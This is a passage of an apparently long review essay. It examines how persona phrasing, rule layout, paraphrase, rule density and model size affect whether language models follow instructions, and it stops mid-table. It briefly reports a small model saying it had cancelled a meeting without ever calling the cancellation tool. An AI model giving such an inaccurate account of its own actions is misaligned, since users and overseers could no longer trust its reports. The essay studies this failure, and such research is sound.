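A persona prompt can tell a model to be someone, as in "You are a Hispanic woman", or to think about someone, as in "Think of a Hispanic woman". If phrasing decided whether a model acts or describes, the second version should produce more distant answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in five open models, using personas from 15 demographic groups. A third version presented the persona through an interview in which the character had already answered questions about gender, race and home.

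One of their measures counts marked words, which a model uses significantly more often for one group than for a reference group. Switching from "You are" to "Think of" changed this count significantly in only two models, raising it by 1.5 words in Llama-3.1-8B and lowering it by 1.0 in OLMo-2-7B. The interview lowered it in all five models, by 3.5 to 15.3 words.

The two phrasings differed more in how often the models wrote in a language other than English. When the prompt stated outright that the character was Hispanic, OLMo-2-32B did so in 72.2% of its self-descriptions after "You are" and 98.8% after "Think of". The effect was reversed in OLMo-2-7B, where the rates were 31.0% and 3.8%.

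The comparison only weakly tests the difference between acting and describing, because the model had to speak for the character in both versions. The "Think of" prompt went on to ask how the woman would describe herself, and both versions asked only for that self-description. The results can't show what would happen if a system prompt said "A good assistant answers in three sentences" instead of "Answer in three sentences".

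Models sometimes dropped the persona and refused or answered as an AI assistant. The rate was no more than 2.4% in three of the models, but it reached 100% in Gemma-3-27B for some combinations of persona and prompt, particularly with interview-style prompts and nonbinary personas. Lutz and colleagues suspect that the persona conflicted with a directive to behave as an AI assistant. They had put every persona in the user's message, and they expect that moving it to the system prompt would make this less frequent.

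## Do layout and wording change what a model does with rules?

The baking site could write its five rules as a bulleted list, a paragraph or a table. It could put them in the system prompt or before the visitor's question, and word one as "Use Celsius" or "Temperature unit: Celsius". A label such as "Example:" can greatly change what a model does with the sentence after it, so these choices might matter too. If an essay-like layout makes a model treat rules as text to read rather than follow, experiments that vary only how the rules are presented should show it.

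### Four layouts and up to 160 rules

For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Netanel Eliav asked five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Every prompt included five demanding rules, which set a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word and a closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules concerned single words. Eliav wrote every set of rules in four layouts: markdown (which marks headings and bullets with symbols), plain lines without the symbols, flowing prose, and a table. He put the rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message, before the request for an essay. He ran each combination 20 times, which produced 960 essays per model and 4,800 in all. A program checked every rule. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

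These are the all-rules rates, averaged over the layouts and placements:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 or 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

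At 80 rules, only 4 of 800 essays followed every rule. Full compliance falls partly because a longer list gives a model more chances to break a rule, but models also seem to follow each rule less reliably. If failures were independent, Sonnet 5's results would mean it followed each rule an average of 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40, even though the average rule gets easier as the list grows.

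Eliav controls for this change in the mix of rules by also scoring only the five that every prompt contains. He reports that the rate still falls to about zero by 80 rules. This comparison is more telling because the scored rules stay the same as others are added. An essay that must include dozens of particular words may well exceed its word limit, but Eliav doesn't say which of the five rules failed. He also didn't test prompts padded with filler, so the extra length may have contributed to the drop.

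He describes the fall to zero as independent of layout. Once every layout scores zero, though, the all-rules rate can't show a difference between them. The per-rule rate still can. These are the differences at 160 rules, in percentage points:

| Model | Markdown minus plain text | User's message minus system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.2 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.8 | −8.7 |
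| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | −4.8 | +5.1 |
| Qwen 27B | −0.7 | −1.8 |

Only Qwen 35B showed a steady and growing gap between markdown and plain text, doing better with plain text at every number of rules from 20 up. Placement made more difference than markdown in four of the five models, helping two and hurting the other two. It had opposite effects on the two Qwen models.

Differences of a few points can matter at moderate densities, even if they look minor beside the effect of adding rules. If a prompt has 40 rules and failures are independent, raising the chance of following each rule from 96.5% to 97.5% would raise the chance of following all 40 from 24% to 36%.

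The prose layout comes closest to testing whether models follow rules less when the rules read like an essay. Four of the models did not. At 40 and 80 rules, their per-rule rates ranged from 0.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher with prose than with plain lines. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception, and it failed in an unusual way.

### Replies that check the rules instead of following them

At 80 rules, Gemini's per-rule rate was 10.7 points lower when the rules were written as prose than when they were written as plain lines, and 15.0 points lower when they were in a table. Eliav read the affected replies and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like a check of the rules. He takes this text to be hidden reasoning that leaked into the visible reply.

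Such a reply describes the rules, judging by its output, because it contains text about them instead of the essay. These replies are closer to the contrast between acting under rules and describing them than anything in the keyword experiments, and they depended on both the layout and the number of rules. But checking a text against rules is part of following them. The model had evidently treated the rules as instructions, and probably failed in the step from reasoning to answer. Eliav does not count these replies separately, and a rule-by-rule score partly hides them, as it did with the describing reply about yeast.

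The Qwen models sometimes mixed the two kinds of text. Eliav had switched off their hidden reasoning, so any planning had to appear in the reply itself. In 43 of their replies, he found an essay that followed the rules alongside planning text or a second copy of the essay. He extracted the essay and scored it alone. This fairly tests whether a model can write the essay, but a visitor to the baking site would have received the planning too. A reply that opens with planning also breaks the rule about the first word.

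### The same layouts around facts

Eliav's second experiment used the four layouts for information rather than rules. He generated a fictional world of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, then gave the models between about 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it. Some questions asked for a fact in the text, some misstated one, and some asked for a fact the text didn't contain.

Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled nearly every fact in every layout. The layouts then began to differ:

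| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |

Plain text was by far the worst layout for Haiku and the best for Sonnet at the longest length. Each percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times, so a few unusual questions could shift it. The same facts also take 22% to 37% more tokens in the other layouts than in plain text, so the stated lengths are only nominal. At the longest setting, Sonnet received about 374,000 tokens of plain text but 512,000 tokens of tables, and plain text might have done best there partly because it was shorter. Length can't fully explain the result, because the tables were longer than the markdown and still did better.

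Three quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers with markdown at that length were statements that it had too little information. Such answers also became common when a question contained a false claim. Haiku never declined to answer these questions at 2,000 tokens, but it declined 89.6% of them at 128,000. No model invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about missing facts, although a model that declined every question would also have scored perfectly there.

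These results show that the best layout for one model can be the worst for another, and that the ranking of layouts can change with the length of the text, even for the same model. The results concern finding information in a text, so they are only weak evidence about whether a model obeys instructions in one.

### From a bare label to conversational prose

A prompt can ask for only a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested whether compact models still reply with only a label when the prompt is reworded. They took 150 requests from four types of task and wrote five variants of each by changing the words, changing the sentence structure or expanding the content. They gave all 900 prompts, including the originals, to five models from 2025 at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model always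 picks its most likely next token. The variants could make a model reply in conversational prose instead, which Liu and Meng call output-mode collapse.

Their main figure is that only about 22% of replies to the reworded label and multiple-choice prompts contained the correct label, while about 78% drifted away from the possible answers. A program searched each reply for the correct label as a whole word, so these shares don't show how many replies turned into prose. For a positive review, "I'd call this review positive, since the writer loved the ending" passes the search even though it is conversational prose, while the single word "negative" fails even though it has the requested form. Because the two shares add up to 100%, the 78% must include any replies that gave only a wrong label. The 22% also covers only the reworded prompts, so it can't show by itself how much the rewording changed.

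The sentence about the film's ending does the task and breaks only the instruction about form, so even a reply in prose wouldn't necessarily describe a rule. Liu and Meng's result mainly shows that a format rule can lose its effect. They found that the type of task predicted this loss better than the choice of model did.

### A paraphrase that loses a word

The result of a paraphrase test depends on whether the new wording still contains every instruction. Maiti and Chowdhury publish their prompts in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, so anyone can check this. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return a JSON object containing the category, a short quotation supporting it, and a list of three telling phrases. They wrote three paraphrases of the prompt and ran each version three times.

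The table gives the share of replies from which a program could extract valid JSON. The last column compares the categories a model chose under the original prompt with those it chose under the paraphrases.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Same category as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% | 94–95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% | 83–94% |
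| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 91–93% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% | 20–35% |

Qwen2.5-7B almost always chose the same category, but it produced extractable JSON less often under two of the paraphrases. The drop wasn't chance, because under the original prompt the model produced JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of news items. The other four models produced extractable JSON at least 84% of the time with every prompt.

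However, the paraphrases were less equivalent than Maiti and Chowdhury intended. The original prompt and the second paraphrase specify that the JSON object must be "valid" and that the phrases must form a list. The first and third paraphrases, the two on which Qwen failed, leave out both points. In the published example, Qwen attempted the task but wrote three phrases separated by commas, without the brackets that would have made them a list. The missing words can't explain Llama-3-8B's results, because it did well on the third paraphrase and badly on the second.

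All four prompts also forbade any text outside the JSON object. No model obeyed this rule in more than 15.4% of replies under any prompt, and Falcon3-7B never did. Maiti and Chowdhury don't say whether the extra text was an explanation of the answer, a comment on the task or a stray symbol, so their results don't show whether the models were describing the rules.

### A manual written for people

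Companies and researchers often give models rules that were first written for people. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested three examples, all codebooks that human annotators had used to classify messages from economics experiments. One defined what counts as a promise. The other two defined levels of strategic thinking, or how many steps of other players' reasoning a person takes into account.

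The researchers varied the prompts' content and layout separately. The shortest prompts gave only one-line descriptions of the categories, while the full prompts reproduced the codebook's definitions, background and theory. Each prompt appeared in five layouts, from markdown with headings and bullets to unformatted text. The experiments took about 703,000 calls to four models.

The accuracies below are for messages from a voting game, one of the two strategic tasks. The last two columns show how many of 12 comparisons with markdown, across all three tasks, were significant at *p* < 0.001.

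| Model | Short prompt | Full codebook | Full codebook with examples | Layout effects, short prompt | Layout effects, full codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 52.5% | 70.2% | 78.3% | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 50.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.1% | 70.8% | 82.8% | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

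The codebook's content raised accuracy by 18 to 34 points on this task, and its layout made little difference once the content was included. The short prompt lacked the detailed rules, so the gain over it shows that the models acted under those rules. The codebook was less necessary for promises, where the full text without examples raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by only one point, presumably because the model had already learned what a promise is.

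Rewording had little effect either. Çelebi and Penczynski translated the prompts into Turkish or German and back, and accuracy changed by less than a point in every model when the prompt had no examples. Padding the codebook with irrelevant text made no significant difference to GPT 5.4. The model also did about as well with the raw codebook, which still contained payment details and software instructions for human annotators.

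The models had little opportunity to describe the codebook, though, because the output instructions always required a JSON object containing a category. The study therefore doesn't show what the models would have done with a codebook if they had been free to reply in any form. Its results are also more consistent with the paraphrase experiment than they first appear. Maiti and Chowdhury's models mostly kept their categories too, and their problems were with the output format, which Çelebi and Penczynski never varied.

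### Orders and statements of fact

*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) argues that statements work more reliably than orders, at least across languages, because the force of a command varies from one language to another. For example, "Exclamation marks: disabled" would be more reliable than "Don't use exclamation marks". If models relied on grammar to decide what to obey, however, they might treat the first version as mere information.

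Mason divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into 56 blocks and had a Google model translate it into Mandarin, French and Spanish. He then tested four models with 22 requests in English, each aimed at one removable block. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.853 with the English prompt and 0.736 with the Spanish one, while Mistral Medium 3.1 scored lower with the English prompt than with any of the translations.

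He then removed the blocks one at a time. In Haiku, removing any block from the English prompt lowered the average score, but removing most blocks from the Spanish prompt raised it. For example, removing the ban on time estimates lowered the average by 0.140 in English and raised it by 0.078 in Spanish. Mason concludes that the instructions support one another in English and compete in Spanish. But when he removed blocks in pairs, the mean effect was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish, and the Spanish result is closer to no effect than to competition.

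Two experiments tested whether statements would help. In the first, Mason rewrote a block about saving changes to a program as a bulleted list of what was disabled and what was required. The variance of the block's scores across languages fell by 81%, averaged over the four models. Haiku's score on the block in Mandarin rose from 0 to 1.

The evidence for this is thin. Mason compared the change with those for the 21 blocks he had left alone and found none as large. His *p*-value of 0.045 (1/22) is the smallest that such a test can produce with 22 values. Most of the improvement came from Haiku. Gemini's contribution is unclear, because Mason gives its original score in Mandarin as 1.00 in one passage and 0.00 in another. The rewrite changed both grammar and layout, so the list format itself may have helped.

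In the second experiment, Mason rewrote three blocks of the Spanish prompt, again only for Haiku. The mean effect of removing pairs moved from +0.010 to −0.055, and some of the blocks that hadn't been rewritten also appeared to compete less. But the new wording also changed the prompt's requirements. The original said the assistant must use a certain tool proactively, while the new version only gave the tool's status as "available", which made using it optional.

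Mason also reports that scores for "procedural" instructions varied 2.9 times as much between languages as scores for "declarative" ones. His declarative class includes plain commands such as "Do X", so he is comparing conditional instructions with direct ones, not statements with orders. He ran each request three times at a temperature of zero, which gives little idea of chance variation, and no native speaker checked the translations. One translation changed "Explore", the name of a tool, into the ordinary Spanish verb, after which Haiku largely stopped using the tool.

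Haiku followed the rewritten block even though it was worded as a description, so a model can act under a rule that isn't phrased as an order. However, this was a single block in a system prompt full of commands, and those commands may have made its purpose obvious.

Wording can also claim authority for a rule. Mason cites *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026), in which Yilin Geng and others found that such claims systematically shift which instructions a model prioritizes. Like the earlier test with chief executives and interns, this concerns how a model chooses between two texts when it already treats both as instructions.

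### Which effects recur across models

All five of Eliav's models followed complete sets of rules less often as the sets grew, in every layout and both placements. The effects of layout and placement were much less consistent. The benefit of putting rules in the user's message seems to depend on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with the rules there in Eliav's experiment and slightly better in Lin's message-sorting test, but GPT-5.4 did much worse with them there in Lin's test.

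In seven of Maiti and Chowdhury's eight models, the chosen category stayed the same under most paraphrases, and in the codebook study it also stayed the same when the layout changed. Paraphrasing disrupted the required form more often, but only in certain models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B each failed on a different pair of paraphrases, so testing a new wording on one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

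Of the five models Eliav tested, only Gemini replied with rule-checking in place of an essay. A fault in how Gemini separates its reasoning from its answer explains this better than a general tendency for essay-like layouts to make models treat rules as a topic. If layout had that general effect, prose should have harmed several models, and a table, which looks nothing like an essay, shouldn't have harmed Gemini just as badly.

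It is less clear whether wording matters more when there are more rules. In *Joint Evaluation of Compliance, Planning, and Consistency under Paraphrase*, Bibra, Kumar and colleagues varied the wording and the number of rules for GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models' average compliance with formatting rules ranged from 46% to 56%. But the paper's paraphrase score measures how similar the vocabulary of a model's answers remains when the question is reworded, so it can't show whether rewording changed how many rules the model followed.

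All of these experiments also gave the model a task, such as writing an essay or classifying a message, which made it obvious what the rules were for. Layout might matter much more when a rule document comes without a task. The model could then treat a numbered list as orders and the same rules in paragraphs as a draft for comment.

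## Do larger models act under rules more reliably?

According to the capacity hypothesis, a model treats a dense rule set as text to discuss below some level of capacity and acts under the rules above it. If so, small models should fail in different ways from large ones, as well as more often. Given fifty rules, small models should mostly summarise or acknowledge them, while models above some size should attempt the task. With a hundred rules, that size should be larger. A small model that follows fewer of the baking site's rules than a large one may still be treating them the same way, so a difference in the number of failures isn't enough to support the hypothesis.

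No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether larger models act under rules more reliably. A direct test would vary both model size and the number of rules, and count the replies that only describe the rules. Studies of model size usually count only the rules a model breaks.

The all-rules rate can also make a gradual improvement with size look like a threshold. Consider four models of increasing size that follow each rule 80%, 90%, 95% and 98% of the time. If a prompt has 20 rules and failures are independent, their all-rules rates would be 1%, 12%, 36% and 67%.

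### Reports of models that talk instead of acting

The closest documented behaviour is prompt echoing, in which a model answers a prompt by repeating all or much of it. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and OLMo families do this, even at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. The paper also cites Dai and Fan's 2026 evaluation of extended rule following, which recorded such echoes among its failures.

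*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* attributes echoing mainly to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. A model that echoes its rules instead of following them is describing them by restating them, but it needn't have taken them for a document to discuss, since it might repeat a question about yeast in the same way.

Very small models also sometimes announce an action without performing it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), 18% of actions were prose where the system expected a tool call. For example, a model would say it had cancelled a meeting but never call the cancellation tool. The paper attributes this to the limits of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The largest model it tests has 1.7 billion, so its results can't show whether the problem disappears in larger models. The prose in that example also described the action,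 not a rule in the prompt.

In the blog post *I tested the same self-monitoring role doc on Claude and Gemma 4*, Mekickdemons gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 26B a document with four rules for when an agent should halt, such as when it keeps repeating the same tool call. When asked about its role, Gemma recited all four rules word for word. But when the user told it to keep reading a file until the contents changed, it began to do so. Claude applied all four rules and Gemma fully applied only one, a difference that looks at first like the threshold.

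Gemma recited the rules because the user had asked about them. On two of the tasks it started work, ignoring the rules rather than describing them. On another it refused the request but left out the required halt message. The test also can't show that size made the difference, because it used only four prompts and two models from different companies. Mekickdemons was also promoting the software that supplies the rule document.

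Some evidence from terminal tasks, in which a model works through a computer's command line, suggests that small models fail in the same ways as large ones, only more often. In *Blind Spots* (2026), GPT-5 sorted failed attempts into categories taken from an earlier study. Repeating steps, disobeying the task specification and checking work poorly were among the most frequent failures of every model. All three appeared in a much larger share of the small models' failed attempts than of those by GLM-5.2, a frontier model. However, because the categories were not made for this question, they could miss an agent that only commented on its instructions.

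### One contrary instruction at five sizes

The test that comes closest to isolating size uses a single instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models the same questions twice, with reasoning switched off. One prompt asked for the correct answer. The other asked the model to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the answer to a sum. The researchers calculated how often each model ignored the contrary instruction:

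failure rate = questions given the correct answer under both prompts / questions given the correct answer under the normal prompt

The normal prompt shows the model's default behaviour, so a repeated answer means that the contrary instruction had no effect. These are the failure rates on five of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings:

| Model | School reading test | Science questions (ARC) | Film reviews | Financial sentences | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
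|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 60.7% |
| 2B | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 94.1% | 21.5% |
| 4B | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| 9B | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| 27B | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

The 0.8B model answered 70% of the reading test questions correctly when asked to. When told to choose a wrong option, it still gave the right answer to nearly all of those questions. The 27B model did so on only 4% of the questions it could answer.

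Larger models were much better at following the contrary instruction, but the size at which they started to comply depended on the task and the wording. The failure rate fell most between 2B and 4B on the science questions and between 4B and 9B on the reading test. On the financial sentences, the 9B model did worse than the 4B model, and its failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings.

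This experiment couldn't have detected a model that described the instruction instead of following it. For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, Farajidizaji and Raina compared only the model's scores for the permitted answers, so the model couldn't comment on the instruction. In the arithmetic tasks the models wrote freely, but a reply counted as a failure only if its final number was the original answer. A reply that discussed the instruction or made an arithmetic mistake would usually have counted as following it. The arithmetic figures for small models are also unreliable. The 2B model's failure rate, for example, is based only on the 11 or so of 180 MultiArith problems that it solved under the normal prompt.

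### Size, reasoning and conflicting instructions

Larger models may follow one kind of rule more reliably but not another. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as five ways of capitalising a field name. In one test, each instruction had a priority number, and the model had to follow the one with the lowest number. In another, an operator's instruction in the system prompt conflicted with a later instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note. The table shows how often the Qwen3.5 models followed the priority rule in the first test and the operator in the second, counting only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

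| Qwen3.5 model | Priority rule, reasoning off | Priority rule, reasoning on | Operator's instruction, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 50.8% | 53.5% | 28.2% |
| 2B | 53.6% | 69.7% | 31.4% |
| 4B | 65.8% | 87.5% | 15.7% |
| 9B | 72.5% | 91.2% | 11.7% |
| 27B | 93.9% | 98.5% | 34.7% |
| 35B-A3B | 67.9% | 93.6% | 23.7% |
| 122B-A10B | 75.7% | 95.4% | 36.8% |

From 0.8B to 27B, models followed the priority rule more often with each increase in size. There was no such trend for the operator's instruction, which the 9B model followed less than half as often as the 0.8B model did.

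The two largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 35B model uses 3 billion and the 122B model uses 10 billion. Without reasoning, the 122B model scored close to the 9B model, and the 35B model scored close to the 4B model. The number of parameters a model uses for each token may therefore predict its score better than its total number does, although two models are weak evidence.

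Reasoning can also matter more than size. The 4B model with reasoning followed the priority rule more often than the 122B model without it. Laddha and colleagues used the same weights for each model in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the gain from reasoning, but differences in sampling settings might explain part of it.

Training may matter as much as either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which always reasons, followed the operator's instruction 75.7% of the time, about twice as often as the 122B Qwen model. When Laddha and colleagues also counted replies that followed none of the instructions, the rates were 51% for gpt-oss and about 30% for Qwen. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above user messages, but the two families also differ in chat format, so the comparison doesn't prove that this training caused the difference.

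When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.92% of any model's replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword count. The count covers only replies that followed one of the instructions. It leaves out replies that just discussed the instructions, so it is weak evidence that even the smallest models rarely discuss their rules.

Laddha and colleagues also varied the number of instructions from 2 to 12 in all 14 models, which is the closest thing to a test of model size and instruction density together. They found no consistent effect across families, but they used only ten sets of instructions, and even the longest was short compared with IFScale's.

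### How many assignments can a model recall?

To act under fifty rules, a model presumably has to track which requirement applies to what. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured this kind of recall directly. They gave models a list of *K* names, each with a one-token obligation, and then asked for the obligation of one name chosen at random. A model was correct if it scored the right obligation higher than any other in the pool of possible obligations. Guessing would succeed 4% of the time.

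Their threshold, *k**, is the shortest list on which recall falls below the midpoint between the model's recall with one name and chance:

recall with *k** names < (recall with one name + chance) / 2

For a model that recalls a single obligation 96% of the time, the midpoint is 50%. A *k** of 4 would then mean that it gave the right answer less than half the time once the list had four names. These are the results for three series of models:

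| Series | What varies | *k** |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B parameters | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B parameters | 3, 10, 24, 16 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Base model and three stages of later training | 16, 16, 16, 16 |

The highest value the test could record was 24, so the true figure for the 3B Qwen model may be higher.

Pythia's developers trained every size on the same data so that researchers could study the effect of size. Among these models, a 29-fold increase in parameters raised *k** only from 3 to 4. The 1.5B Qwen model, with a *k** of 10, did better than the 12B Pythia model, so parameter count is a poor proxy for this kind of capacity across model families. It can be a poor proxy within a family too, since the 7B Qwen model scored below the 3B one.

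Size did matter among smaller models. Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured recall in finer detail for 12 models of up to about 3 billion parameters and estimated *K*₅₀, the list length at which recall falls halfway to chance. For the 11 models with a measurable value, it grew roughly as a power of the number of parameters *N*:

*K*₅₀ = *c* × *N*^0.82

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies *K*₅₀ by about 1.8. If the same relation held up to 12B, the largest Pythia model in the table would have about 16 times the capacity of the smallest. *K*₅₀ and *k** aren't identical measures, but such an increase should have shown up in *k**. Pythia's threshold rose until 2.8B and then fell, so the relation may hold only for small models. Ravulapalli and Chadha found this relation after inspecting the data and haven't yet confirmed it on new models.

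Across the wider set of 29 models, the median *k** was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for those with modern ones. "Recipe" covers differences in data, architecture and release date, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Exceptions included the older OPT-6.7B, which reached 24, and the modern OLMoE, which reached only 6. Among the small models with detailed curves, recipe made no detectable difference after controlling for size, but only three of those models were modern.

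A model that can recall a long list in a short prompt may fail to recall it in a long one. With eight names and no filler, eight models had recall rates between 27% and 96%. Adding 256 tokens of unrelated text before the question lowered every model's rate, to between 10% and 31%, and the models with higher capacity didn't consistently hold up better.

The OLMo-2 results bear on the difference between recalling a rule and following it. Training the base model to carry out requests left *k** unchanged, although such training can greatly change how a model treats an instruction. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore warn against reading the result as evidence that the training had no effect. They separate recall from obedience with a simple identity:

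violation rate = *r* × *v*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *v*₀

Here *r* is how often the model recalls everything a policy requires, *v*₁ is its violation rate when it does, and *v*₀ is its violation rate when it doesn't. Suppose a model recalls all the rules 80% of the time, violates the policy in 30% of those cases, and always violates it otherwise. Its overall violation rate is 44%. Perfect recall would reduce this only to 30% if *v*₁ stayed the same. A larger model that recalls more rules may therefore still break many of them.

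### Large models restate things too

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) found a form of restating in one of the strongest models it tested, which is some evidence against the idea that restating is a sign of low capacity. The study scored 16 models on whether they offered help that the user needed but hadn't asked for. In the hardest cases, the user had just indicated that the task was finished, and the model had to offer something useful based on an earlier detail. For example, it could advise a user who is about to load a car for an event to pack last whatever they'll need first.

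A classifier model sorted 1,079 failures in these cases from eight of the models. In 45% of them the model repeated finished work, and in another 44% it made generic closing remarks. Repetition made up 83% of failures for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, but also 69% for GPT-5.5. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than GPT-5.5, mostly failed with generic remarks.

GPT-5.5 still had the highest pass rate in these cases, at 37.2%. It also ranked first under two judge models from other companies, though by a much smaller margin. Restating finished work made up 69% of its failures, which shows that this can be a capable model's most common failure. But because the 69% is a share of failures, it doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 repeated itself nearly as often as the small models did.

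The result is only an analogy for the capacity hypothesis, because the task didn't involve following a list of rules and Harfi and colleagues explicitly exclude instruction following from what they measure. A model that repeats a finished packing list is restating its own work rather than a rule.

A follow-up experiment suggests that low scores on this task don't always reflect low capacity. Harfi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria as a system instruction and had it answer again. Excluding ties, human raters preferred the new answers to the default ones in 80% of 144 comparisons.

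### The model that wouldn't stop talking about dogs

Users sometimes suspect that a model ignores its rules because of its size. In *System Prompt Ignored*, a post on the discussion page for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the user publicmutiny describes a system prompt that told the model not to discuss dogs and to talk about cats instead. The model talked about dogs anyway. publicmutiny had read that size can affect how well a model follows system prompts and asked whether this was the reason.

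But this checkpoint, or saved version of the model, is a base model. In a copy of its model card, Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, lists its training stage as "Pretraining" and advises against using base models for conversations. Qwen gives the same advice for its 7B base model, so the warning isn't about small size. Qwen publishes a separate instruction-tuned 0.5B version. Unless the user loaded that version instead, the lack of instruction tuning explains the failure at least as well as size does.

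The user had checked that the prompt was correctly formatted as a chat, but formatting doesn't make up for the missing training. publicmutiny also mentions adding the user's input "to the system prompt", so the ban and the question may have been in the same message. Either way, the model ignored the ban rather than describing it.

Many other comparisons between small and large models have similar problems:

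| Comparison | What differs besides size |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on refusing in words while complying | Release |
| IFScale models with early and late declines | Developer, release date and, in some cases, reasoning |
| Pythia 12B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on recall | Data, architecture and release date |
| Gemma 4 26B and Claude Opus 4.7 on halting | Developer and training |

The Qwen3 tracking test is better because it stays within one family, but it didn't test whether the models obey rules.

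### A comparison that would isolate size

A better test would use instruction-tuned models of several sizes from one release, all with reasoning off and with the same chat format, numerical precision and sampling settings. It would leave out mixtures of experts, because their size can mean either total or active parameters. Each model would answer the yeast question with no rules and then with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rules, in several wordings. The experimenter would label every reply as acting, describing, ignoring or failing. Running the same models with reasoning on, and then their base versions, would show how much reasoning and instruction tuning matter at a fixed size.

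Even within one release, a developer may train small models differently from large ones. Researchers could avoid this by giving every size of Pythia the same instruction tuning. The resulting models would be weak by current standards, but size would be almost the only difference between them.

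## Do models act under real policies and agent instructions?

Following the baking site's five rules does not disadvantage the visitor. Real company policies and regulations are longer, often apply only in certain cases, and may require something the user would rather avoid.

Suppose the site's system prompt also tells the assistant to recommend only flour from certified mills. A visitor with little money asks for flour, and the assistant recommends a cheap uncertified brand. The assistant may have treated the rule as binding but let the visitor's budget override it, or it may have read the rule as background about the site's suppliers. Both could produce the same reply. An override is more likely if the model follows the rule when it has no reason to break it, breaks it when it has one, and states the exception in its reply. A model that read the rule as background should recommend uncertified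 flour to rich visitors too.

### Airline fees, taxes and basketball trades

An early test with real documents gave models no reason to break the rules. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RULEARENA*, collected 95 rules from American Airlines' baggage policy, US tax instructions and the agreements that govern how NBA basketball teams sign and trade players. They put up to 20,000 tokens of these rules in a prompt and set six models 816 problems, such as working out a family's income tax. They scored missed rules separately from misapplied ones:

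recall = relevant rules that the model applied / all relevant rules

application correctness = rules that the model applied correctly / all rules that it applied

For example, when a bag is both too big and too heavy, the airline charges only the higher of the two fees. One model correctly found a $200 fee for weight and a $30 fee for size, but missed this rule and charged $230.

| Model and problems | Recall | Application correctness | Right final answer |
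|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, easiest airline | 61.6% | 86.2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, hardest airline | 54.8% | 81.3% | 0% |
| o1-preview, easiest airline | 88.8% | 96.8% | 54% |
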